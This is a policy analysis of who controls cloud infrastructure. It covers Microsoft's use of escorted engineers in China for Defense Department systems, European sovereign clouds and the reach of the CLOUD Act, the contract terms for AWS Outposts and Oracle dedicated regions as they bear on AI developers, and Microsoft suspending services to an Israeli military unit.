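Microsoft argued for looser citizenship requirements for cloud staff on the grounds that non-citizens also help write the software the government buys. Indy Crowley, a Microsoft program manager, once asked an official from FedRAMP, the US program that assesses the security of cloud services, whether only US citizens had worked on the code in products from vendors such as IBM. The official could not be sure. Crowley told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that the government should not treat the cloud any differently. But a finished product can be tested before installation, while an engineer repairing a running system sends commands that take effect at once, often under pressure to fix a fault quickly.

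### Digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department's rules barred foreigners from accessing the systems, so Microsoft placed a "digital escort" between each engineer and the system. The escort was a US citizen with a security clearance, often an employee of a staffing company.

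A typical job began when an engineer in China filed a request to work on a fault. An escort in the United States accepted the request and met the engineer in an online call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall setting, and sent the commands, which the escort copied into the government system.

The arrangement depended on escorts recognizing harmful commands, and many could not. The contractor Insight Global advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred". An escort there told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

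Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received specific training. It also described automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he helped develop the system, said that audit logs could reveal problems and that the remaining risk was minimal. ProPublica found no attack carried out through an escort but noted that it is difficult to know whether one occurred. The systems were unclassified but held material that directly supported military operations.

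These controls provide some protection, but most seem better suited to catching mistakes than to stopping a skilled engineer who wants to hide something. A log records a malicious command only after the escort has entered it, and someone with the right expertise still has to notice it.

Reserving a cloud for government customers does not address this risk, because the engineers in China were not customers and a check on account holders, such as GovCloud's, would not have found them. The escort had formal control because only the escort could enter commands, but often only the engineer understood what a command would do. A regulator who asked which company operated the control plane would have been told Microsoft, whether or not anyone in China was involved.

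An AI developer that has a provider run its dedicated campus faces a similar risk. Exclusive use keeps other companies' work off the machines, but the provider's maintenance staff may still be able to damage the system or steal a model. The developer would need to know who those people are, where they work and what they can do without supervision.

Cost explains much of Microsoft's choice. Defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the government cloud directly. Crowley said Microsoft rejected this because the extra labor would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. Providers keep prices low partly by using the same specialists for all their regions, and they lose that saving if each reserved region needs its own.

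### What the Defense Department knew

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escorts and that the government had approved them. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to the department in February 2025. In it, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who requested access to Azure Government, its cloud platform for government customers. Microsoft did not mention that these personnel included foreigners working abroad, or that escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

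An official who read the plan closely could have learned that unscreened people took part in maintenance, but not that some of them were in China. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the company it paid to assess its security, but not directly to federal officials.

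Despite its strict rules and large budget, the Defense Department did not learn from its provider's paperwork how the provider staffed these systems. Smaller customers are unlikely to do better unless they have the right to inspect staffing records and operating logs.

### The ban and what counts as access

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems in July 2025, shortly after the first report. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems. In August the department sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and began investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security. ProPublica described such a letter as less serious than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract.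 Microsoft had also used engineers in China to maintain systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested it would stop this too.

The department's September 2025 rules, described by ProPublica, allow foreign staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work under escort, although Hegseth had called for a complete ban. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands used and the settings changed. NIST's guidance already called for technically qualified escorts during maintenance at restricted government sites, and the department applied the same principle to remote work.

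Congress put the ban on people from adversarial countries into law in December 2025, as part of the annual defense policy act. According to ProPublica, the defense secretary must prevent individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from having direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. The secretary also had to brief the congressional defense committees by June 1, 2026, and must do so annually for three years afterward. When the law passed, the department did not answer ProPublica's questions about the status of its investigation and audit.

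Accounts of the law differ on whom it covers. ProPublica describes a ban on people based in the four countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* refers to citizens of foreign countries of concern. ProPublica's description would cover an American working in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, and GovWin IQ's would do the reverse.

Under the escort system, Microsoft could say its engineers had no direct access because somebody else entered their commands. The new wording includes "indirect" access, so the person who decides what to enter can count as having access too. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary software updates. An engineer in China who writes part of a program that US staff later test and install also influences the system, but banning such work would rule out much of the software cloud providers use.

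## Sovereign clouds and the question of whose law reaches the operator

European governments worry about American cloud companies much as the US Defense Department worried about what engineers in China could do to its cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Philippe Latombe, who chaired a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the three companies' sworn testimony to the inquiry in May 2026. A US court could order any of them to hand over a European customer's data, and US sanctions could make them stop serving that customer.

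Cloud companies have responded with sovereign clouds, designed to keep data, operations or ownership under one jurisdiction's control. Many cover only one or two of the three.

### Location, staff and ownership

A promise about location commits the provider to storing and processing the data in a particular country or region. This can help a customer comply with rules on exporting personal data, and it determines whose police can enter the building. But courts in the provider's home country can still give the provider orders.

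Some providers also reserve administrator jobs for local residents or citizens, as AWS does in GovCloud. That makes it harder for someone at a foreign head office to log in and copy the data. But the local staff still work for the foreign company, which can give them instructions or replace them.

A cloud is best protected from foreign law when a local company owns and runs it, because a foreign court then has no parent company to give orders to. The local company may still depend on foreign software and chips.

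A cloud can have all of these features and still serve many customers. Amazon (2023) announced its European Sovereign Cloud as a service for all European customers, who share it as they would any public cloud. Conversely, a French AI developer that rented a whole campus in Texas from an American company with maintenance staff in several countries would have sole use of the machines but no sovereignty.

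### What counts as control under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is the US law that comes up most often in this debate. It grew out of a warrant that US prosecutors obtained for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over what it held on American servers but refused to produce emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court ruled in its favor. Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court could decide the case. *18 U.S.C. § 2713* now requires providers to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that, for the contents of communications, a court must first find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime.

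Congress did not define control. In *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) examine how courts have interpreted that phrase in older rules on evidence. They distinguish legal control, which can come from owning the company that holds the data, from day-to-day control, which comes from handling the data in the ordinary course of business. Strong evidence of either can be enough to establish control, and a court may also combine weaker evidence of both.

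A US company would almost certainly control data held by its wholly owned British subsidiary. A smaller stake might also be enough. As a rough guide, Hemmings and colleagues borrow from US banking law, which treats 25 percent of the voting shares as control and presumes that a holder of less than 5 percent has none. It is harder for prosecutors to obtain a parent's documents through its subsidiary, because a subsidiary does not automatically control them. Courts therefore look for further evidence, such as shared managers or routine access.

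A company can also have control without owning anything. If a British firm hires an American one to process its personnel records, a US court could order the American firm to produce them because it handles them as part of its normal work. The court would be far less likely to order this if the contract merely allowed the American firm to open a database that it had never opened.

In one case they discuss, a contractor ran a database for the state of Alaska, its only customer for that service. Alaska objected when a hospital sought access to the database in a lawsuit. The court found that the contractor had possession and custody of the database, and required it to give the hospital's expert access on site. The contractor had to disclose the data even though Alaska decided what it was for.

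US law is not unusually broad in this respect. Belgian courts have made Yahoo and Skype produce data stored abroad because they offered services in Belgium, even though neither company had an office there. EU rules adopted in 2023 let an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. Moving data from an American provider to a European one therefore changes which governments can easily demand it, but does not put it out of reach of all of them.

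### A German trustee for Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft tried to give up control over its customers' data while still supplying the cloud. In 2015 it announced two data centers in Germany, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, with T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, as "data trustee". Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* describes the service, part of Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, as a physically isolated copy of Azure that the trustee operated. Microsoft could not access customer data without permission. T-Systems supervised any access it was permitted, under German law, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model*.

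Microsoft would have had a good argument against a CLOUD Act order. It owned the technology, but the trustee controlled access to the data, and Microsoft's staff did not handle the data in their daily work. Its position was stronger than that of a firm that has the right to open a database but does not use it, because Microsoft had no such right.

The software was the weak point, because Microsoft still supplied it. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* raised the possibility that a foreign government could compel Microsoft to build in a back door. That would go much further than the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to preserve and disclose data they already control. A trustee could reduce the risk by inspecting each update, if it had the source code and enough skilled engineers.

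The service seems to have ended for commercial reasons. In 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers and adding features, though existing customers could keep using what they had, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model*. Nextcloud, which competes with Microsoft, quoted the German newspaper Handelsblatt as calling the service "over-priced, under-performing and unpopular with customers". The newspaper's sources put Microsoft's losses at more than 100 million euros. *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany* (Cherry, 2018) reported that Deutsche Telekom would not be the trustee for the data centers that followed. Microsoft has since closed the original service.

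T-Systems could block Microsoft's access to the data, but it could not keep the product going when too few people wanted to buy it. The arrangement therefore did not protect a customer that feared losing its cloud over a political dispute from losing it for commercial reasons.

### Amazon's European subsidiary

Amazon has kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud, which launched in January 2026 with its first data centers in Germany, and a German subsidiary is responsible for it. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only AWS employees who live in the EU control daily operations, including technical support and entry to the data centers. AWS's *What's new* adds that the company is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens.

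AWS manages the encryption keys by default. Julien Lépine, who represented AWS at the French hearing, said AWS had set up a company in Europe to manage security keys. Customers can also keep their keys with an outside firm, such as the French defense company Thales. Amazon updates the software many times a day, but the European staff have all the source code and, according to Lépine, can install and maintain it themselves.

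Amazon has also planned for a break with the United States. Its *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* states that the cloud can run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. The contracts promise customers twelve months' notice before Amazon ends any service. That promise would be valuable if Amazon left the market for business reasons, as Microsoft did in Germany, but its value is less certain if the US government ordered Amazon to stop at once. Latombe asked whether the contracts provided for nationalizing the subsidiary in that situation, and requested a written answer.

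None of this removes Amazon's legal control. Amazon owns the subsidiary, so under the test that Hemmings and colleagues describe, a US court would almost certainly find that it controls the subsidiary's data. Shared management would be further evidence. One of the two managing directors is also a vice president for sales at AWS, and three of the five advisory board members named at the launch are Amazon employees, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. If a US court ordered Amazon to produce data, the outcome might depend on whether the managers in Germany followed instructions from Seattle or refused because European law forbade disclosure.

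The Dutch government commissioned a legal study of this cloud from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Ministers summarized it for parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). The firm judged it unlikely, but certainly not inconceivable, that the United States would gain access to customer data or that sanctions would suspend the service. The ministers concluded that the cloud did not offer full sovereignty and said their priority was to study and contract with European suppliers.

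Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Sovereign cloud* that some critics of American cloud companies thought the study too lenient. The law firm did not assess whether Amazon's technical safeguards work, so its estimate of the likelihood is mostly a judgment about law and politics. Arnaud David of AWS nonetheless cited the study at the French hearing as finding an interruption of service improbable, but said he was not ruling one out.

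### Local companies running American technology

Two French companies, Bleu and S3NS, run American cloud software themselves. Orange, a telecommunications company, and Capgemini, an IT services company, created Bleu to run Microsoft's software. Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's. Both designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, the French security certification for clouds that hold sensitive data. S3NS obtained it in December 2025, while Bleu was still waiting for it in May 2026.

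Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that it owns no part of Bleu and has no operational control over it. Bleu's own staff run the service, support the customers and send the bills, on equipment that has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Google owns 5 percent of S3NS and has an observer on its board who cannot vote or veto decisions. Thales has surrounded Google's software with layers of security that Google cannot access. In both cases the operator and its customers can keep the encryption keys away from the American supplier.

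S3NS's update process illustrates this separation. Google places each update on a secure quarantine server, where Thales, which has access to the source code, examines it and decides whether and when to install it. Google does not know what happens after delivery. If Google finds a serious flaw, it delivers a fix the same way, and Thales can assign more engineers to install it faster.

An order addressed to Microsoft or Google would probably fail against these structures. Google's small stake carries no voting power on the board, and neither supplier handles the data in its ordinary business. A US order could still reach the operators through their parent companies, because Thales, Orange and Capgemini do business in the United States. In the 1980s, US courts made the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, produce records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua after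 prosecutors investigating drug crimes served an order on its Miami branch. A prosecutor would have to show that a US court had jurisdiction over the parent company and that the parent controlled the data in France, which would be harder than serving an order on Amazon.

These companies would have more trouble if the supplier withdrew. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if it has a problem getting updates. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, said that systems without updates do not stop overnight and that serious risks would take six months or more to build up. But Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, cited the French cybersecurity agency's estimate that attackers take an average of five days to find and exploit a flaw. Other specialists had told her it takes 24 hours.

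These estimates are compatible because a cloud can keep working long after it has become unsafe. Limantour pointed out that attackers usually need to exploit several weaknesses in sequence, so defenders can block an attack without fixing every flaw. An operator with the source code can also fix some flaws itself. Even so, a year without the supplier looks more like time to move to another system than lasting independence.

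In Germany, Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, uses Microsoft's technology to serve public bodies. As with Bleu, the local company employs the administrators and controls access, while Microsoft supplies the software and its updates. Delos would therefore face the same problem if Microsoft withdrew.

China has gone further in separating American cloud companies from the clouds that carry their names. Two Chinese companies, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia, operate the AWS regions there, and a third, 21Vianet, operates Azure. The operators employ the staff who run the services and deal with customers, while Amazon and Microsoft supply the technology. Since the American companies do not own the operators, a CLOUD Act order would have little legal basis unless Amazon or Microsoft staff routinely handled customer data. Chinese authorities, however, can give the operators orders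 directly. Customers still depend on American technology, which the US government can restrict through export controls.

The structures with the best public documentation compare as follows.

| Question | Microsoft Cloud Deutschland | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Bleu | S3NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the administrators? | T-Systems, for work involving customer data | AWS, which hires EU residents | Bleu | S3NS |
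| Who controls access and keys? | T-Systems controlled access | AWS by default; customers can hold their own keys | Bleu and its customers | S3NS and its customers |
| Who supplies updates? | Microsoft | Amazon; European staff have the source code | Microsoft | Google, after checks by Thales |
| What happens if the supplier withdraws? | The service closed | European staff run it from their copy of the code | It keeps running, with growing security risks | Thales has promised twelve months of service |

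### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that data public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft through UGAP, the French state's central purchasing body, would never go to US authorities without France's explicit permission. He replied that he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Microsoft would hand over the data if compelled to, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

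The law Carniaux described had been in force for seven years. His answer attracted attention because European customers had often treated a data center in Europe as sufficient protection, and a lawyer for one of the largest providers had said under oath that it was not.

Disclosures of this kind seem to be rare. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2026 that the company had never given foreign authorities data from a French public-sector customer. She knew of one case involving a private company in the previous three years. IBM reported one CLOUD Act request involving EU data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Memorandum*.

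These figures may be incomplete. A Sénat report names the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 as two other powers that US authorities can use against cloud providers. Requests under the surveillance act are often secret. Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, said that US law allows Google to publish the number of these requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

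Chatelain asked all three companies what they would do if they had exhausted every appeal and a US judge still ordered them to hand over French data. De Bilbao repeated that Microsoft challenges such orders in court. David replied that AWS had never faced the situation. Only Geraud de Lescazes answered directly, saying that Google cooperates with judges in every country where it operates.

The right to challenge an order is also limited. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for challenges where disclosure would break another country's law. According to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a provider can use it only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. The EU had not concluded one by early 2026, so a provider challenging an order for a French customer's data would have to rely on comity, a general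 principle under which US courts weigh the interests of other countries.

### Whether technical controls are enough

The providers mainly reply that they cannot hand over data they cannot read. David argued that the law only obliges a company to provide data to which it has technical access, and that AWS's Nitro system prevents AWS staff from reaching customers' data. Microsoft lets customers keep the only copy of their encryption key. It also offers confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside the processor even while it is in use. De Bilbao said that these measures, together with the company's legal challenges, reduced the chance of disclosure to practically nothing.

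This argument is strong for the contents of a customer's files if the customer holds the key, but many customers may not. When Chatelain asked what share of customers used each level of protection, neither Limantour nor Lépine knew. When the provider manages the key, the customer relies on the provider's account of how its system works.

The supplier also writes the software that enforces these protections. Microsoft's confidential computing partly addresses this problem by checking the software's version before releasing a key, and blocking the work if the version is not the expected one. This should prevent someone from secretly swapping in altered software. It would not help if the official version contained a back door, unless the customer or an independent inspector could find it in the code.

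Encryption also does not keep a service running. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) argues that American companies' sovereign clouds fail to resolve European concerns about either confidentiality or continuity. On continuity, critics can point to the recent case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed to Latombe that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use.

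De Bilbao called the likelihood of a general shutdown extremely low or even nonexistent, because Microsoft has invested so much in Europe that a shutdown would be "suicidal". That is a good reason to doubt that Microsoft would choose to cut off a whole country, but it is less reassuring for a single customer under sanctions, whose business Microsoft could lose without much harm. An AI developer with its own campus would also be a single customer, though a very valuable one.

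### A provider with one customer

A company that runs a data center for one AI developer might have a defense under the CLOUD Act that a public cloud lacks. The US Code defines a remote computing service as the "provision to the public" of computing, so the company could argue that this part of the Act does not apply to it because it offers nothing to the public. The Act also covers electronic communication services, so the argument might fail for a site that carries the developer's messages. If the company also ran a public cloud, a court would have to decide whether to consider the whole company or only the site.

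Winning this argument might not help the company much, because prosecutors could still try an ordinary subpoena, which uses the same test of control, as in the Bank of Nova Scotia cases. Justice Department officials told Hemmings and colleagues that the department's policy is to get evidence from the data's owner where possible, and the owner is easy to find when a site has only one customer. But if the developer itself were under investigation, prosecutors would have a good reason to approach the operator.

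The operator would probably find it hardest to protect its own records. In the dispute over the Irish emails, Microsoft accepted that a court could make a bank hand over its own records of transactions at a branch abroad, but argued that the court could not demand the contents of a customer's safe deposit box there. An AI model on a rented machine resembles the contents of the box, while the operator's metering logs resemble the transaction records. If the developer held the encryption keys, an American company running a campus in Europe might be unable to read the model, but it would still know how much computing the developer had used.

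## What the contracts let provider and customer do

From its own data centers, AWS can block new work on an Outposts rack, but it needs a contractual right to do so. It publishes standard terms for Outposts in a general Customer Agreement and more detailed Service Terms. These terms allow separately negotiated agreements, so a large customer may well have better conditions than the published ones. Oracle publishes some conditions for its dedicated regions and settles others in each customer's order.

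### Who owns the equipment and who may touch it

Under the AWS Service Terms of May 2026, AWS keeps all rights in an Outposts rack and is "not selling, renting, leasing, or transferring" any of them to the customer. The customer may not transfer the rack, or any interest in it, to anyone else, for example by using it as security for a bank loan. But the customer must pay for any damage to the rack while it is in the customer's building, unless AWS caused the damage.

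The customer must give AWS staff prompt and reasonable access to install, inspect, maintain and remove the equipment. The customer may not require them to sign anything before entering, and any document they do sign is void. This could be a problem for a hospital or factory that asks all visitors to sign a confidentiality or safety form. Nobody else may open, move or repair the rack without AWS's written permission, except in an emergency such as a fire alarm.

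Customers who use EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, also waive any right to physical access to AWS's servers or possession of them. The terms for each service still apply when it runs on Outposts, so a customer can have a server on its own premises without any right to possess it.

Oracle likewise owns the computing and network equipment in a dedicated region, and may carry out planned audits inside its secure area. It seems more flexible than AWS about the customer's entry rules. Redress Compliance's *Oracle Dedicated Region in 2026* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that helps companies negotiate with Oracle, describes a checklist that customers complete before installation. Customers state which background checks or security clearances Oracle's engineers need, how much notice the engineers must give, and whether they may bring phones, laptops or cameras. Strict rules can delay repairs,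 so the guide recommends writing these rules into the contract to avoid arguments about who caused an outage.

Only AWS, or someone it authorizes, may move an Outposts rack. Customers install the smaller Outposts servers themselves, but they need AWS's consent before moving one to another building. If a regulator wanted providers to report where their AI chips were, a similar clause would help, because a customer that moved the chips without telling the provider would be in breach of contract.

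### Whether the customer is buying a service or renting a machine

A company that leases a machine gets to use it for a period and usually decides how to run it, whereas a company that buys a service gets a result from equipment the provider chooses and maintains. AWS's terms expressly rule out a lease. Oracle took the same view when it launched its dedicated region. *Oracle offers to put its new cloud technology inside customer data centers* quotes a statement that "the customer is buying cloud services" while supplying space and power.

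These are the providers' own labels, and they fit less well when one customer has a rack to itself for years. The machines stay in the customer's building and serve only that customer, which may owe a minimum payment whether or not it uses them. With Outposts, the customer also bears some risks that a cloud provider normally carries. AWS's usual uptime commitments do not apply to services running on the rack, because AWS does not control the building's power, cooling or network.

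Oracle accepts more of the risk. It aims for the same 99.95 percent availability for virtual machines as in its public cloud, if the customer spreads an application across separate groups of hardware. Oracle (2026) excludes from its unplanned downtime any outage of the customer's data center and any downtime outside the hours when its staff have agreed to be on site. But it still promises a working service, which a company that only rented out servers would not normally do.

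The best reason to call both products services is that the providers continue to operate the control plane, install updates and replace failed parts. AWS can also terminate or replace a virtual machine when the underlying hardware fails or is retired, so the customer has no claim to a particular server. If the customer's own staff took over all these tasks, as they can in some air-gapped installations, the arrangement would differ little from a lease, whatever its name in the contract.

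Oracle's hosting policies classify its Cloud at Customer products as "Public Cloud Services" deployed at the customer's data center, or at one the customer rents from another company. Dedicated Region used to carry the Cloud@Customer name, so this classification probably covers it. Under NIST's definitions, a region reserved for one organization is a private cloud, so Oracle seems to use "public" to describe the kind of service it sells rather than who may use it. The classification would still make it hard for Oracle to tell a regulator that it was only an equipment supplier at such a site.

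### Minimum spending and length

Oracle launched its dedicated region in July 2020 at a minimum of $500,000 a month for three years, or $18 million in total. Oracle described this as a commitment to consume cloud services, with no separate hardware purchase. The customer also had to set aside 2,200 square feet of data center space, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle introduces lower-cost version of its full on-premises cloud stack* (2022).

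In June 2022 Oracle introduced a version that needed 60 to 75 percent less space and power on average. According to the announcement carried by IT Brief New Zealand, its entry price was around $1 million a year for a typical customer. The entry price at launch had been $6 million a year. Oracle has since cut the smallest installation to three racks, but it now asks for a five-year commitment.

If the 2022 price still applied, five years would cost about $5 million, less than a third of the original commitment. Redress Compliance points out that a smaller annual minimum can add up to more money over a longer term, but that doesn't happen with the published figures. Oracle's product page gives no current minimum, however, and individual offers may differ.

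Oracle intends to charge the same for each service as it does in its public cloud, so the customer also pays for the building, power and cooling. A customer that rents its data center needs to be sure it can keep the space for the full five years. The building's owner, the customer and Oracle then all have a stake in the same site, much like the companies behind an AI campus.

According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, Oracle bases the minimum payment on the same first-year forecast it uses to size the installation. The minimum tends to be too high because the people who write the forecast usually want their company to approve the project. In roughly 10 to 15 negotiations that the consultancy supported in 2024 and 2025, the median customer committed to 35 percent more than it used in the first year. The sample is small and the consultancy sells advice on this problem, but the incentive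 it describes is plausible.

Its guide gives the example of a company that agrees to pay at least $2.7 million a year. Delays in moving its software limit its use to $2 million in the first year and $2.4 million in the second. By the third year, its use exceeds the minimum, but it has already paid $1 million for computing it didn't use. The guide suggests a minimum that starts lower and rises as the company moves specific pieces of work to the new region. It also recommends asking Oracle to carry unused amounts forward. Under Oracle's general terms for annual cloud credits, the customer gets no refund for credits left at the end and still owes any unpaid part of the full amount.

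Charging by consumption therefore gives the customer less freedom than in a public cloud. Once usage falls below the minimum, using less does not lower the bill. Like the bidders for the CIA's cloud, Oracle needs some protection of this kind because it cannot sell the spare capacity to anyone else.

AWS offers Outposts with several contract lengths and payment options. The customer must keep one of AWS's enterprise support plans for as long as it has the equipment. Since June 2026, customers have been able to get a quote within seconds, place and renew orders, and arrange the equipment's removal through AWS's website or software tools. Customers previously relied on AWS staff for all of this, according to AWS (2026). As a result of the change, AWS's employees may know less about why a customer wants a rack. A provider with a duty to verify its customers would have to build the check into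 the ordering system or do it before installation.

### Resale and the customer's own users

The AWS Customer Agreement of June 2026 forbids customers from reselling AWS's services and requires AWS's written consent before they transfer the agreement to another company. Without these limits, a company other than the one AWS verified could end up using the machines.

Customers may still build products on AWS and offer them to their own users. They are responsible for what those users do, and must immediately suspend any user they find breaking the rules. An AI developer that sells access to its model seems to be in this position, since it is selling its own product. If it rented spare machines to another developer, it would be reselling AWS's service. A developer that lets a client train a customized model on the same machines is harder to classify, because the client is paying partly for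 the model and partly for the computing.

AWS makes an exception for some reserved virtual machines, letting customers sell the remaining months of reservations they no longer need through a marketplace. AWS processes the payment and collects tax information from the seller. But customers can't resell or transfer Capacity Blocks, which are reservations for machine learning, and AWS may cancel a purchase if it suspects that the buyer intends to resell. So AWS already keeps closer control over who uses this capacity than over who uses ordinary servers, though its reasons may be commercial.

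Oracle sells the right to resell as a separate product, Alloy. When it introduced Alloy, Oracle (2022) said that operators would be able to add their own hardware and services. Some machines in an Alloy data center might therefore be outside Oracle's contract.

### What happens at the end

When an Outposts term ends, the customer can renew it, return the equipment or continue month to month. If the customer returns a rack, AWS gives at least five business days' notice before decommissioning it.

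Under its general Customer Agreement, AWS leaves a customer's data in place for 30 days after termination, and customers who have paid their bills can retrieve it. The 30 days do not apply if AWS ends the agreement because of a serious breach or a government request. Oracle gives customers 60 days after the end of the service period to retrieve their data. Redress Compliance advises customers to negotiate the rest of the exit in advance, including certificates that Oracle has destroyed the storage media and a timetable for removing the equipment.

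An AI developer could probably copy its trained models within either period, but finding enough chips elsewhere to keep using them could take much longer. A customer using three racks can plan to move in a few months, while one that fills a large data center may not find another site with enough capacity.

Both companies also promise notice before they retire a product. AWS gives at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function of a generally available service, except in cases like emergencies or legal requirements. Oracle promises 12 months "where reasonably practical". These promises apply when a product is withdrawn from all customers, so they give little protection to a single customer the provider wants to cut off.

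### Rules of use and grounds for stopping service

AWS's customers must follow its acceptable use policy and the law. The Service Terms add specific rules, including a ban on mining cryptocurrency. Customers must also comply with AWS's Responsible AI Policy, but only when they use AI services and features that AWS provides. A developer that rents plain machines and trains its own model on them may therefore fall outside that policy.

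AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to run the services or comply with the law. But the promise does not cover the machine identifiers and labels that AWS receives, because AWS's terms define content to exclude them.

Customers must also give AWS any information about their content that it reasonably requests to verify their compliance. AWS could therefore ask an AI developer what a large job was for without looking inside the machines. The developer might give a false answer, but that would itself breach the agreement.

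If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content is illegal or seriously violates its terms, it normally notifies the customer and gives them two business days to remove it. After that, AWS may remove or disable the content itself, or suspend the service if it cannot. AWS may act without warning if the content is illegal or threatens its systems, or if a government asks it to.

The agreement also lets AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice for reasons that include unpaid bills, insolvency, suspected fraud, a serious breach of the agreement, and use that creates a security risk for AWS or anyone else. The security provision is broad enough to cover a customer using an AI system to break into other companies' networks. During a suspension, the customer still owes the charges AWS bills.

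AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A government could therefore get AWS to end the agreement without a court order, if AWS was willing. The customer would have little financial recourse, because the agreement excludes liability when the services are unavailable and caps most other claims at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

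AWS may remove Outposts equipment if the customer breaches the terms. Oracle makes its services conditional on the customer and its users meeting their obligations. Oracle may suspend access to a service if the customer doesn't move to a supported software version in time.

These terms give the providers ample grounds to act, and they still apply to a customer that has a rack to itself. AWS may suspend a customer whose activity could harm other AWS customers, but such harm is less likely on equipment that nobody else uses, so AWS would have to rely more on harm to outsiders or on a breach of its rules. A developer that commits billions of dollars to a site would be unlikely to accept a clause that let the provider end the contract with 30 days' notice.

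### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft used powers of this kind to cut cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store and analyze vast amounts of intercepted civilian communications, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). The Guardian's August 6 article cited several people who said the files included recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. SecurityWeek noted that the Associated Press had also reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure earlier that year.

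On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. Microsoft noted that its standard terms of service prohibit this type of use.

On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Smith wrote in the message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), that the review was still under way but had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft ended specific subscriptions, including some for storage and AI, and told the ministry of its decision. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

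According to Smith, Microsoft never looked at the ministry's content. The reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith also thanked the Guardian because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments to customers.

Billing data can show how much storage a customer bought, where it was and which AI services the customer used, but not whether the stored files are phone calls or how the customer obtained them. Emails between Microsoft's staff and the customer could help with that if the two sides had discussed the purpose of the work. Smith did not explain which records were decisive. SecurityWeek wrote that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, which is stronger than Smith's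 own wording.

So a provider can enforce a rule about how customers use its machines without reading their files, but it may need someone else to tell it where to look. Microsoft had some of the relevant records before August 2025, since it bills for storage and AI services, but it announced the formal review only after the press published an allegation specific enough to check. A duty to keep usage records would have preserved the evidence, but that duty alone probably would not have led anyone to connect a large storage account with surveillance.

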